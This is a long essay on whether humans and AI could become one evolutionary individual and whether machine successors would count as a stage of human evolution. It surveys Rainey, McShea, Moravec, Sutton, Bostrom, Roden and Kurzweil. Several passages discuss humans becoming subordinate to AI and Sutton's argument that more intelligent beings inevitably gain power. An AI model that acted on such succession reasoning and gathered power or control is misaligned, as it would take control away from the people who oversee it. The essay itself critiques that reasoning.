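
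### Reeds in a pond

It is hard to explain how a group begins to reproduce. Complex abilities usually evolve because those who have them leave more offspring, but groups can't evolve the ability to reproduce in this way unless they already have offspring. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) proposes that groups start with a scaffold, an outside condition that makes them vary, reproduce and inherit before they can do so by themselves.

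Rainey imagines a pond full of single-celled microbes that need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface. A cell can stay there if it sticks to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a floating mat. The reeds stand far enough apart to keep the mats separate, so the mats differ from one another. Eventually a mat grows too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat drifts to the empty reed and starts a new mat, which resembles the one its founder came from. No cell has evolved to live in a group, but the mats now vary, reproduce and inherit because of how the reeds are spaced.

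Selection then acts on both cells and mats. Inside a mat, the fastest-growing cells do best in the short run. Over time, slower-growing cells that make strong glue may do better, because their mat lasts longer and has more chances to spread. If selection continues, the mats may evolve their own way of sending out founders and no longer need the reeds. Rainey counts the mats as units of selection even while they still depend on the reeds.

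### Red and green bacteria

For Rainey's paper, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested what a scaffold could do for unlike partners. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. They put equal numbers of both into 60 wells on a plastic plate, where the mixture glowed yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an equal mixture and discarded the others. They then moved two samples of about 100 cells from each surviving community into fresh wells, which brought the total back to 60. They repeated this for 35 cycles. In a control experiment, they chose the 30 survivors at random.

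Green cells grew faster than red ones and had taken over every control community by the end. When the researchers selected for yellow, both kinds of cell remained after 35 cycles.

Chance differences between samples make this possible. Suppose green cells multiply 20% more than red ones in each cycle. Without selection, an equal mixture would contain about 590 green cells for every red one after 35 cycles. But nearly one in five samples of 100 cells from an equal mixture contains at least 55 red cells. A sample with 55 red and 45 green cells would be almost perfectly balanced by the end of the next cycle, so the researchers would keep it.

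The experiment is good evidence that selection among groups can overcome selection among the cells inside them. It doesn't show that the groups could reproduce without a scaffold, because the researchers made every transfer by hand. Rainey expects a mutant would eventually appear whose interactions with the other strain kept the mixture even. Communities with this mutant would produce more faithful copies of themselves and replace the rest. In mathematical models, such interactions evolved and kept working without the scaffold, but this is still a prediction for these bacteria.

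### Copying a parent's AI

People already vary, reproduce and pass on traits. AI assistants can also vary, because each adapts to its user, but they have no offspring. Rainey's solution is to copy whatever a parent's AI has learned onto a new device for the child. If the law required everyone to carry such a device and pass on its contents, it would play the same role for people as the reeds do for the microbes. Each person and device would form a pair, and the pairs in the next generation would resemble the pairs they came from.

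Suppose a woman's AI assistant learns to spot early signs of illness in her children, so more of them survive. Each child's assistant starts with the same skill, and so do the grandchildren's. The skill becomes more common because the family has more descendants, just as a useful gene would.

Rainey thinks copying only one parent's AI would probably work best. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. If mitochondria came from both parents, the two sets could compete inside the child, and a harmful kind could spread by copying itself faster. Copying one parent's AI would avoid similar competition between two AIs.

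After that, Rainey expects people and their AI to grow more dependent on each other. AI needs people from the start. People who worked especially well with their AI would leave more descendants, until neither could manage without the other and the law was no longer needed. He calls such transitions "imminently realizable".

A government could pass the law soon, but its evolutionary effects would take far longer. The bacterial experiment completed its 35 cycles in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations of 28 years each would take 980 years. Even a strongly favoured gene can take several thousand years to become common, and the law would have to stay in force throughout, despite changes of government. AI could adapt to people much faster by learning, but that would not cause children to be born more dependent on it.

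Rainey also considers the objection that AI is just another tool, like a hammer, which people can make, pass on and benefit from without becoming one organism with it. He accepts that the two cases are similar but says that AI can learn from a person and respond at once, which a hammer can't. This could help people and AI adapt to each other, but it doesn't make AI easier to inherit. Few people use the same software as their grandparents, although a hammer can be passed down unchanged over that time.

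### Three routes and today's AI

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argued that growing dependence could make humans and AI one evolutionary individual. They imagined an AI system embedded in societies around the world that persists and changes but doesn't reproduce. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The release calls the idea speculative but mentions some early signs, including that AI influences whom people meet as partners and that people rely on it for memory and decisions. These signs suggest that AI can already affect how many children people have, but not that the children inherit it.

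In a blog post with the same title as the article, the biologist Deric Bownds (2025) reads the article as suggesting that competition between cultures could become faster competition between combinations of culture and AI. That would require several such combinations, because selection could not act on a single worldwide system with no rivals.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) set out three ways humans and AI might become linked. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from human work, whereas the complex cell began with two separate microbes. Some cancers show that a living body can produce a new lineage. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, tumour cells that began in one animal have spread to others and continued to evolve long after the first animal died. These cells harm their hosts, but Rainey argues that such a lineage could in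 principle become part of its host's life cycle.

| Route | What reproduces | Would it create a new individual? | How well it fits the way people get AI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persists without reproducing | Only people | No, but AI could change which people have more children | Well, because companies keep retraining and updating central models |
| AI forms its own lineages | People and AI, at first separately | Yes, if the two lineages become reliably linked | Poorly, because developers and users choose what to copy, and the copies mostly go to strangers |
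| Children inherit AI as part of their development | The person and AI together | Yes | Poorly, because parents can pass on devices and accounts but rarely a model of their own |

Rainey says that current large language models broadly fit the route in which AI persists without reproducing. He also describes a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only if they use a particular AI. People's reproductive success would then depend on the AI, but the person and the AI still wouldn't reproduce as a unit.

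Most users share a small number of models that companies run in data centres. This is like pouring all 60 wells of the bacterial experiment into one flask and refilling every well from it. The wells might still differ a little by chance, but none would be the parent of another.

Companies also replace their models often. Suppose a new one appears every year, and 90% of what a family's assistant has learned survives each change. After 28 years, only about 5% would be left to pass on. Stored notes and preferences might survive better, although a new model could use them differently.

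Improvements to AI also spread between unrelated people. If one family's assistant became unusually good at spotting illness, its maker could give every customer the same feature in an update, and the family would lose its advantage. This matters because a partner that passes only from parent to child does well only if the family does. Aphids have inherited certain bacteria from their mothers for more than 100 million years, and neither partner can now reproduce normally without the other. A cold virus, by contrast, can thrive while making its hosts ill because it spreads between strangers.

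Models that anyone can download come closer to forming lineages of their own. Programmers copy and alter them, and other programmers alter the new versions, producing something like a family tree. But people mostly choose models for their usefulness, and a model can spread widely even if its users have no children. Rainey notes that AI lineages would blur the boundary between evolution and design. If these lineages evolved independently, their interests could diverge from people's, and the partnership would need a way to control cheating.

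Rainey's copying law could make inheritance more reliable, but it would also have to stop people from freely changing assistants and companies from giving everyone the same improvements. Parents might have to accept a worse assistant for their child than the one their neighbours could download.

Language raises another difficulty for the idea of inherited AI. Children learn it largely from their families, it shapes how their minds develop, and they depend on it all their lives. Yet Rainey counts language among the inventions that changed human evolution without creating a new individual. This may be because neighbours usually speak the same language, which leaves few differences between families for selection to act on. A widely shared AI model would have the same effect. For Rainey to treat AI differently, families would need distinct AIs that stay distinct for generations.

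The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey aims to state the conditions under which biologists could recognise a transition, not to predict one. The institute planned to discuss the topic at a workshop in Plön in November 2026.

### Societies and businesses

Rainey thinks a society whose whole population shares an AI is unlikely to become the new individual, though it might seem a better candidate than a single person with a device. He imagines a state that assigns people to groups, forbids movement between them, and makes successful groups split in two and replace the others. The groups would reproduce, but only while someone outside kept enforcing the rules. Each person would have strong reasons to break burdensome rules, so Rainey doubts that the groups could maintain themselves. One way around this,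 which he calls "truly horrific", would be for a single woman to bear all of a group's children, as a queen bee does.

The American biologist Daniel McShea is also doubtful. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares human societies with cells, bodies and colonies. His four reasons concern societies rather than pairs of people and machines:

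- A society has no clear boundary. A person can belong to a family, a profession and a tennis club that all have different members, whereas a cell belongs to one body.
- Societies rarely reproduce. They mostly persist or grow, which gives selection far fewer variants to choose from than a population with many offspring.
- People can change roles. A firefighter can become a pianist, but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell.
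- People have not lost body parts as a result of living in societies. Cells in complex bodies have fewer internal structures than single-celled organisms that must do everything for themselves, while humans can still survive alone in the wild.

McShea admits these comparisons are mostly impressions and says researchers could test them, for example by measuring how often people interact inside and outside their groups. He doesn't claim to have shown that a human transition is impossible.

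A person paired with a personal AI would avoid some of these objections, because the pair would have a clearer boundary and could reproduce as often as people do. But people can change assistants even more easily than jobs. The worldwide AI that Rainey and Hochberg imagine would also persist and grow without reproducing, which McShea considers a very slow way to produce complex adaptations.

Greater dependence alone would not overcome this. People today rely on one another for food, technology and institutions that no small group could replace. But *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out that this dependence doesn't make their society able to reproduce. A city that relies on outside food, for example, doesn't produce daughter cities as a result.

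In his 2026 paper, Rainey suggests that businesses might be better candidates for becoming evolutionary individuals. They already vary and compete, but they don't normally reproduce in the evolutionary sense. AI could change this by storing a company's knowledge, routines, and training and decision-making methods in a form others can copy. A successful hotel could then pass its whole way of working to a new hotel with new staff, which could pass it on to others with small changes. Competition would favour the versions that produced the most successful descendants.

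This is the most plausible of Rainey's proposals in one respect, because a business could copy itself within weeks instead of waiting for children to grow up. But the staff would join as adults and could leave, so the hotel and its workers wouldn't reproduce together the way a cell and its mitochondria do. Hotel chains already copy manuals and software from one site to another, but a head office can usually change them everywhere at once. Hotels would evolve separately only if each could keep its own versions of these and pass them on.

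### An individual without a mind

An evolutionary individual doesn't have to think. An oak tree, for example, reproduces and evolves as a whole without having a mind. A human–AI partnership could likewise become a unit of selection without forming a mind, so a new stage of evolution would not by itself bring new understanding.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what would make such a partnership one thinking system. Shi distinguishes five degrees of closeness:

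| Relationship | Example | Status, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | Someone asks AI to translate a menu | Current tools |
| Support for thinking | AI organises notes while the person sets the goals and judges the result | Common |
| A stable joint routine | A writer and an AI regularly respond to each other's drafts | Emerging |
| A shared history | Past exchanges and corrections change what both do next | Possible in some systems |
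| One system of thought | The two jointly keep, use and revise memories of events | Not established |

The examples are only illustrations, but they show why depending on a machine isn't enough to make it part of a person's mind. By Shi's standard, a navigation app is outside a driver's mind even if she would be lost without it. To show that she and the app had become one thinking system, researchers would need to find that her recollections changed the app's record and that the record changed how she later remembered or reasoned. The shared memories would also have to help with different activities, such as planning and conversation, and she would have to remain able to correct them. Shi presents this standard as a theoretical choice, and other accounts draw the mind's boundary elsewhere.

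In *Cognition spaces* (2026), Solé, Seoane and colleagues use "humanbot" for close partnerships between people and AI. They describe the partners as linked but still distinct. Even a much closer mental partnership might have no evolutionary importance. For example, if a childless person and an AI came to think as one, the combination would end when the person died unless someone found a way to reproduce it.

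### What happens to the parts

In past transitions, the parts usually lost much of their independence. Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that probably had well over a thousand genes, but human mitochondria have only 37. The cell's nucleus now contains the genes for most of the proteins they need. Once the nucleus supplied a protein, a mitochondrion could lose its own gene for it without harm. Each loss made it harder for mitochondria to live outside the cell.

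Selection acting on the whole also favours parts that don't compete with one another. A body whose cells all multiplied as fast as possible would soon die of cancer. In 2014, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues, including Rainey, reported an experiment in which mats of bacteria became better at producing new mats while their cells became worse at growing as individuals. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, give another reason for the parts to become simpler, which is that simple parts are easier to control, though intelligent ones may be more useful to the whole.

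Rainey argues that having made the AI would not protect humans from losing control to it. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls most of the cell's activity, while the bacterium became the mitochondria, which supply energy. If AI were better placed to coordinate information and reproduction, humans could end up like the mitochondria, necessary but subordinate. In the business version, companies might keep employees mainly for their willingness to follow AI's decisions.

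Hochberg is less worried. He says in the institute's 2025 press release that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many past transitions reduced autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. However, the stability of the whole need not benefit its parts. An assistant that led its users to have more children could spread even if it also made them lonely and anxious. Mitochondria have been enormously successful in numbers, but few people would want to live under similar conditions. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to guide how they evolve with AI so that they can still act for themselves.

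People could lose some of that ability long before selection changed their bodies. Once a copying law took effect, they could no longer refuse an AI or decide freely what to pass on to their children. Rainey warns that a government or a political or religious group could also alter the copied programs to make people serve its goals.

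## Whether machine successors would be a stage of human evolution

Machines could also replace humanity instead of partnering with it. Some people who expect this welcome it because they see the machines as humanity's children and the change as the next step in human evolution. Their view depends on what makes a machine a descendant and on whether whatever comes later in evolution is higher or better.

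### Moravec, Sutton and Harari

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken over. He compared the machines of his day to newborns that needed constant care and expected them to become as complex as people within a century.

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) explained why he saw this as evolution. Natural selection changes a species over many generations, but an animal that can learn may pick up a useful habit in an afternoon, and people can pass habits on in words. Moravec thought that once machines could think as well as people, culture would no longer depend on bodies built from DNA, and each generation of machines could design a cleverer one. He thought a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because protein is stable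 only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and brain cells switch less than a thousand times a second.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, made a more general case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation decides for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
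3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of his argument, but the last is open to doubt because the cleverest people rarely run countries or own most of the land. The step is more convincing when applied to species, since humans have far more power than chimpanzees, although chimpanzees didn't build humans and had no chance to set conditions. The conclusion also combines two very different outcomes. Augmented humans would include people alive today or their children, while a succession to AI need not include any people.

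Sutton calls the change one of four great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Plants and animals are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton thinks people are now entering an "age of design", in which designers understand the minds they make and can therefore change them at will. Current AI fits this description badly, because engineers design the training process but can't read most of what a network has learned.

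In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari said that Homo sapiens would very likely disappear within a century or two. He expected people, "or at least some of us", to upgrade themselves into something more different from us than we are from Neanderthals, rather than be killed by robots. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) reports that he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "we are probably one of the last generations of homo sapiens". By September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he was describing AI as an "alien species" that could cause human extinction. Unlike an alien species, upgraded people would be our descendants by almost any standard.

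Even in Harari's earlier forecast, only some people would choose to upgrade themselves. He feared that the rich would turn economic inequality into biological inequality, and that most other people would become a "useless class" with no military or economic value. The upgraded could displace them without their having chosen anything.

### Huxley and Teilhard

The idea that evolution might direct itself is much older than AI. The British biologist Julian Huxley wrote in 1957 that humanity had in effect become managing director of "the business of evolution", whether or not it wanted the job. He called the belief that the species could transcend itself "transhumanism". However, he described the result as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which would exclude a machine that merely took over. Huxley also led the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The history of eugenics shows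 that the phrase "humanity directs its own evolution" is misleading, because in practice some people decided whether others could have children.

The French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin borrowed Huxley's description of humans as evolution become conscious of itself. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he described a layer of thought spreading around the Earth and drawing minds together until they met in God at what he called the Omega Point. Huxley wrote an admiring introduction to the English translation. The biologist Peter Medawar thought the book was largely nonsense, and it offers no mechanism that a biologist could test. Moravec's article ends with a similar picture, but without God, in which a civilisation spreads out from the Sun, turns lifeless matter into mind, and may eventually make the whole universe "an extended thinking entity".

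### What makes a successor a descendant

Sutton suggested to Patel that humans might be like the Neanderthals, who gave rise to Homo sapiens. In fact, the Neanderthals were mostly our cousins. Their line and ours separated more than half a million years ago, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread through their territory. The two groups interbred, so people whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Modern humans succeeded the Neanderthals, but nobody calls us a stage of Neanderthal evolution. If descent means inheriting genes, a machine that replaced people would have even less claim to be a stage of human evolution.

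People also use "descendant" more loosely, for someone who carries on a person's mind or way of life. These meanings give three tests, and the usual candidates for succession have very different results.

| Successor | Genetic descent | Continuity with a human mind | Inherited culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited children | Yes | No, each child begins a new mind | Yes, through upbringing |
| People copied into software | No | Perhaps | Yes, through their memories |
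| AI trained on human writing | No | No | Partly |
| AI designed by earlier AI | No | No | Indirectly, and perhaps less each time |

Gene-edited children are clearly human descendants. Every newborn has about 60 or 70 small mutations that neither parent had, so editing a handful of variants would change fewer letters of DNA than random mutation does. The chosen changes might matter much more, though.

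Moravec wanted to continue as a person and not just have heirs. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient holds a button to try the program in place of the tissue, notices no difference, and lets the surgeon remove that layer. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty and the patient is in a new body. Since the patient never loses consciousness, it is hard to name the moment when one person ends and another begins.

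But Moravec accepted that the same program could run on two machines. Both copies would remember the patient's childhood, and if they went on to lead separate lives, they couldn't both be the original person. Moravec also expected copied minds to exchange memories so freely that "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences". The continuity that made copying attractive would then fade, much as it does in the immortal mind Vinge describes. Nobody can copy a human mind yet. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. A map also doesn't show whether a program built from it would have experiences.

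AI trained on human writing has no human genes and continues no one's life, so the only case for calling it a descendant is cultural. It does inherit a good deal of culture, since a language model can learn from text how people argue, console one another and tell jokes. But people can inherit a culture without descending from those who made it, as a Japanese scholar does when she masters Latin poetry. "Heir" describes her relation to the Romans better than "descendant", and it also suits this kind of AI better.

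AI designed by earlier AI might inherit much less. Its makers could still train it on human books, or use only machine-produced records. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), an account of a talk by Sutton, describes his and David Silver's proposal that AI should move beyond human data and learn from its own interactions with the world. If that succeeds, the successors that Sutton asks people to be proud of would have the weakest claim to be human heirs. Although he acknowledges in the interview that whether to regard them as offspring or as strangers feels like a choice, that choice wouldn't affect what the machines had inherited.

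### When a posthuman leaves the human system

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) looks for a definition that covers all four cases without assuming that humans have a fixed essence. He distinguishes the biological species from what he calls the Wide Human, the whole network of people, languages, cities, institutions and machines. Something belongs to this network if it depends on the network to function and contributes to it. Farm animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes are therefore part of the Wide Human.

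Roden then defines a "wide human descendant" as anything that results from a technical process caused by part of the Wide Human or by another wide human descendant. An AI therefore counts as our descendant even if a thousand generations of other AIs separate it from the last human engineer. A descendant is posthuman if technical change has made it, or something it descends from, stop belonging to the Wide Human. Roden compares such a being to a feral animal because it can sustain itself and reproduce outside the human network.

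By this definition, intelligence alone doesn't make something posthuman. A brilliant AI in a data centre is still part of the Wide Human as long as people build its chips, repair its cooling and run its power stations. Roden says this dependence is why the AI of his time had not disconnected. People copied into software would also remain part of the Wide Human, at least until they or their machines could do this work. In principle, a simple robot could disconnect before any of them if it could mine ore on the Moon and build copies of itself. Roden thinks beings less capable than humans are unlikely to disconnect, but he doesn't rule it out.

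He prefers "alteration" to "enhancement" because a posthuman might gain one ability and lose another. For example, beings that shared thoughts directly might stop using language and no longer have beliefs that can be put into sentences. They and humans could then not take part in each other's societies. He also rejects the philosopher Nicholas Agar's proposal to define posthumans as those who can no longer have children with ordinary humans, since that standard makes little sense for beings that don't reproduce sexually.

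Roden's definition gives a useful test of independence, but it settles the question of descent by defining "descendant" extremely broadly. Under it, a self-copying robot on the Moon would be humanity's descendant in the same sense as a person living on in software, and most people who hope for descendants want more than descent in this broad sense.

### Why biologists distrust "stage"

Even if machine successors were true descendants of humans, they would not necessarily be a higher stage of evolution. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said in *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995) that "there is no progress in evolution." He pointed out that life consisted only of single-celled creatures for five-sixths of its history, and he argued that the most common level of complexity has never changed. In his view, people see a trend towards complexity because they look only at the small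 part of life that became complex.

Stephen Jay Gould's *Full House* (1996) explains how complexity can increase when nothing pushes it upwards. Life began about as simple as it could be, so its descendants had little room to become simpler but plenty to become more complex. Suppose 10,000 lineages start on the bottom rung of a ladder. At each step, each lineage is equally likely to move up or down one rung, except that a lineage on the bottom rung stays there instead of moving down. Although nothing pushes them upwards, after 100 steps the lineages will be about 8 rungs up on average, and about 30 of them will be 30 rungs up or more. Most will still be fairly near the bottom.

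This shows that a rising maximum is weak evidence of a drive towards complexity, but selection could still favour complexity in some cases. Big Questions Online's *Does Evolution Have a Direction?* describes Richard Dawkins's view that biological arms races produce progress. Faster cheetahs catch the slower gazelles, so gazelles become faster, which then favours still faster cheetahs. The Institute for the Study of Complex Systems' *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* criticises Gould for denying that general improvement matters in evolution, and *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* accuses him of misrepresenting other biologists as naive believers in progress. Whether an improvement is useful depends on where the animal lives. An image-forming eye is better for seeing than a patch of light-sensitive skin, but fish in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes.

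In *The Problem of Progress*, the philosopher Michael Ruse (2021) counts Dawkins, Julian Huxley and Charles Darwin's grandfather Erasmus among those who believe in evolutionary progress. He describes Charles Darwin as undecided and notes that progress is hard to define. Huxley defined it as greater control over the environment and greater independence from it, a definition that places humans at the top. Darwin saw the danger of defining progress by human strengths. According to The Fortnightly Review (2009), he wrote in a letter that intelligence may seem the chief mark of progress to us, but a bee would no doubt choose something else. Yet in the closing pages of *On the Origin of Species*, he also predicted that bodies and minds would progress towards perfection. The Wilson Quarterly's *Monad to Man*, a review of Ruse's 1996 book, presents this as part of a longer pattern: ideas of progress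 influenced biologists from the beginning, even when they tried to exclude them.

"Next stage" also suggests that evolution follows a set sequence. In *The Evolution of Life on Earth*, Gould called the history of life a series of "contingent and fortuitous events". Mammals, for instance, became the dominant large land animals only after an asteroid impact, which had nothing to do with mammals, helped kill off the dinosaurs.

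Transitions in individuality let biologists describe levels of life without ranking species. They count how many kinds of formerly independent unit are nested inside one another. A bacterium has one level, a complex cell has two because it contains a former bacterium, an animal made of such cells has three, and a honeybee colony has four. Anyone can check the count, but it doesn't measure worth or intelligence, since it places a honeybee colony above a human. A machine that replaced humans would not add a level, because humans would not be among its parts.

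### From later to better

People who call machine succession a stage of evolution often want to say that it would be a good thing. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. Machines will replace humans through an evolutionary process.
2. What comes later in evolution is more highly evolved.
3. What is more highly evolved is better.
4. The replacement of humans by machines would therefore be an improvement.

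Gould would reject the second step. The British philosopher G. E. Moore attacked the third in *Principia Ethica* (1903), partly in response to Herbert Spencer, who had linked good conduct with more evolved conduct. As Ruse (2017) explains, Moore objected to every attempt to define "good" as some other property, whether pleasure, desire or evolutionary progress. It makes sense to ask whether something more evolved is good. If "good" simply meant "more evolved", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. For example, a parasite that has lost its eyes and gut may be the latest product of a long evolution, but a farmer can still sensibly ask what is good about it.

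Moore's argument has limits, because an open question about two words doesn't prove that they refer to different things. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists found out that it is. But this objection only reopens the possibility that evolved things are better, and anyone who believes they are still has to give a reason.

In the London Review of Books' *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes between judging progress by the quality of the species and judging it by the quality of its members' lives. An epidemic that kills everyone without a protective gene leaves a hardier population, which might count as a better species, but it would be hard to call that progress for the people who died. Similarly, a cleverer successor would be an improvement in one quality, but that leaves open whether its members would have better lives.

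A later stage can be better than an earlier one when there is a standard to judge by. In *Progress and Directionality in Science, the Humanities, Society and Evolution*, the philosopher Robin Attfield defends the view that the sciences and humanities make real progress. A modern star catalogue, for example, is more accurate than Brahe's. If machines replaced humans and explained consciousness, science would have progressed, but whether the replacement was good would depend on more than the machines' science.

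### Bostrom on competition among successors

Harari and Sutton say design will take over from natural selection or replication. Design would change where new variants come from, but selection would continue wherever designed beings copied themselves at different rates. Nick Bostrom explored what such selection could do in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), to challenge the comfortable belief that evolution, having produced humans, would keep producing things worth valuing.

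In one of his scenarios, people have become software and can replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same work more cheaply. Someone might buy a better module for arithmetic, then one for negotiation, and eventually one for making plans. People who refuse lose business to those who switch. The result may be a highly productive economy of modules with no one left who experiences anything. In his other scenario, the successors are still conscious, but their lives are all work. Humans enjoy music, play, humour and conversation, perhaps because these once helped their ancestors impress partners and make allies. If successors can check one another's abilities directly, those that spend time on such activities may lose out to those that don't.

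Minds that have given up everything except work could become the majority with only a small reproductive advantage. Suppose one mind in a million is of this kind, and that these minds leave 5% more copies in each generation than the others. They would be the majority after about 283 generations, which would take about 7,900 years for humans, at 28 years a generation, and a little over nine months for software that is copied once a day.

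Bostrom didn't claim that either scenario was likely. Consciousness may be necessary for some kinds of intelligence, in which case selection would preserve it, and play may help minds discover things that constant work would miss. He thought that deliberate control of evolution could also prevent the loss, for example by taxing beings that had given up what people value and supporting those that had not. In the long run, he thought, this control would require a "singleton", a single top-level authority that can enforce its decisions everywhere. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable starts from the absence of such an authority, which on Bostrom's account is also a reason to worry about who would succeed us.

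Roden argues that people can't properly judge posthumans until some exist, so anyone with an interest in judging them has an interest in making them or becoming one. But wanting to know whether something is harmful isn't by itself a good reason to try it. Roden answers a similar objection, based on the precautionary principle, by arguing that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision, including giving up a technology. He says precaution should require reasonable evidence of harm. Bostrom's scenarios describe a way harm could happen that people could watch for before any posthuman had disconnected, though they aren't evidence that it will happen.

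### The case for welcoming succession

People who welcome succession can defend it without assuming that whatever comes later is better. They can say that a life is worth living because of what it contains, such as curiosity, affection and understanding, whether it depends on cells or chips. On this view, if successors had more of these things than we do, objecting to them because they weren't human would be simple favouritism. Humans will change in any case. A person from 10,000 years ago would find much about us strange, but few of us think that makes our existence a mistake.

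Sutton adds that humanity's record is poor and its present condition "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He calls it "kind of aggressive" for people to insist that the distant future go the way they want, because others will want something different and the disagreement may lead to conflict. He would rather people work on their own lives and families, which they can control.

This is a good answer to someone who objects to machines merely because they are machines, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who doubts whether the successors would have the experiences that are supposed to justify them. Nobody has a reliable way to test whether an AI has experiences, and a system trained on human writing would describe feelings fluently either way. Patel also argued that kinship with a future generation doesn't make it safe to give that generation power, reminding Sutton that the Nazis were human. He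 suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not trying to plan their careers. When Sutton asked whether there are values everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that parents can still give their children a good education. Sutton accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people".

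That condition is hard to reconcile with his own argument. If the most intelligent beings gain resources and power whatever anyone decides, they don't need consent from the people who lose them. They could also take resources that people still need, unlike children, who usually inherit the family house after their parents no longer need it.

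## Charts of accelerating history and the limits of analogy

Sutton's four stages of the universe, which end with an age of design, resemble a scheme that Kurzweil published twenty years earlier. Both men present machine intelligence as the next stage in a series, so anyone who accepts the earlier stages has some reason to expect it. Kurzweil also drew a chart on which great changes arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. If the chart is sound, it is evidence that another great change is close, even for someone who knows nothing about computers.

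### Kurzweil's epochs and his chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides history into epochs according to what holds information. He argues that each epoch creates a new ability, which evolution then uses to create the next.

| Epoch | What holds the information | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
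| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Technology that masters the methods of biology |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | Intelligence that spreads into space |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | Nothing further |

Kurzweil puts the present in the fourth of his six epochs, so the last two are forecasts. The epochs also arise through different processes: natural selection produced brains without a goal, whereas engineers design computers on purpose.

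The horizontal axis of the chart gives the number of years since each milestone, and the vertical axis gives the number of years from that milestone to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The milestones run from the origin of life through reptiles, upright walking, farming and printing to the personal computer. The first interval, from the origin of life to complex cells, is two billion years, and the last, from the personal computer to the World Wide Web, is 14 years. The points lie close to a straight line.

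### How a list of dates makes its own line

Suppose a historian names one great event from each of 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the event that begins it, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The line comes from how she spaced her choices, and she could have drawn it even if the world had changed at a steady pace. If she had named an event every thousand years, the line would have been flat.

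A chronicler in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have picked some from about AD 1400, AD 500 and 8500 BC, along with two much older ones, and would have got the same line, ending in 1500. Real chroniclers did favour recent times. The *Nuremberg Chronicle* of 1493, for example, begins with the Creation but gives by far its longest section to the period since the birth of Christ.

People know more about recent events and can't yet tell which of them will matter, so they tend to divide the recent past more finely. Kurzweil's chart lists printing and the experimental method, which are about 150 years apart, as one milestone, but lists the personal computer and the Web as two. A historian in the year 4000 might well treat the personal computer and the Web as a single event.

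In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stops about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to the present and found that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending the line is invalid because the horizontal axis measures time before the present and so can't show the future. He had meant only to show that change has accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, but for the same reason the chart can't show when the next stage is due.

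Kelly took Drum's point further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He wrote that if someone like Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart around 1800, the singularity would have seemed imminent then. Kelly called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever people look back along an exponential curve.

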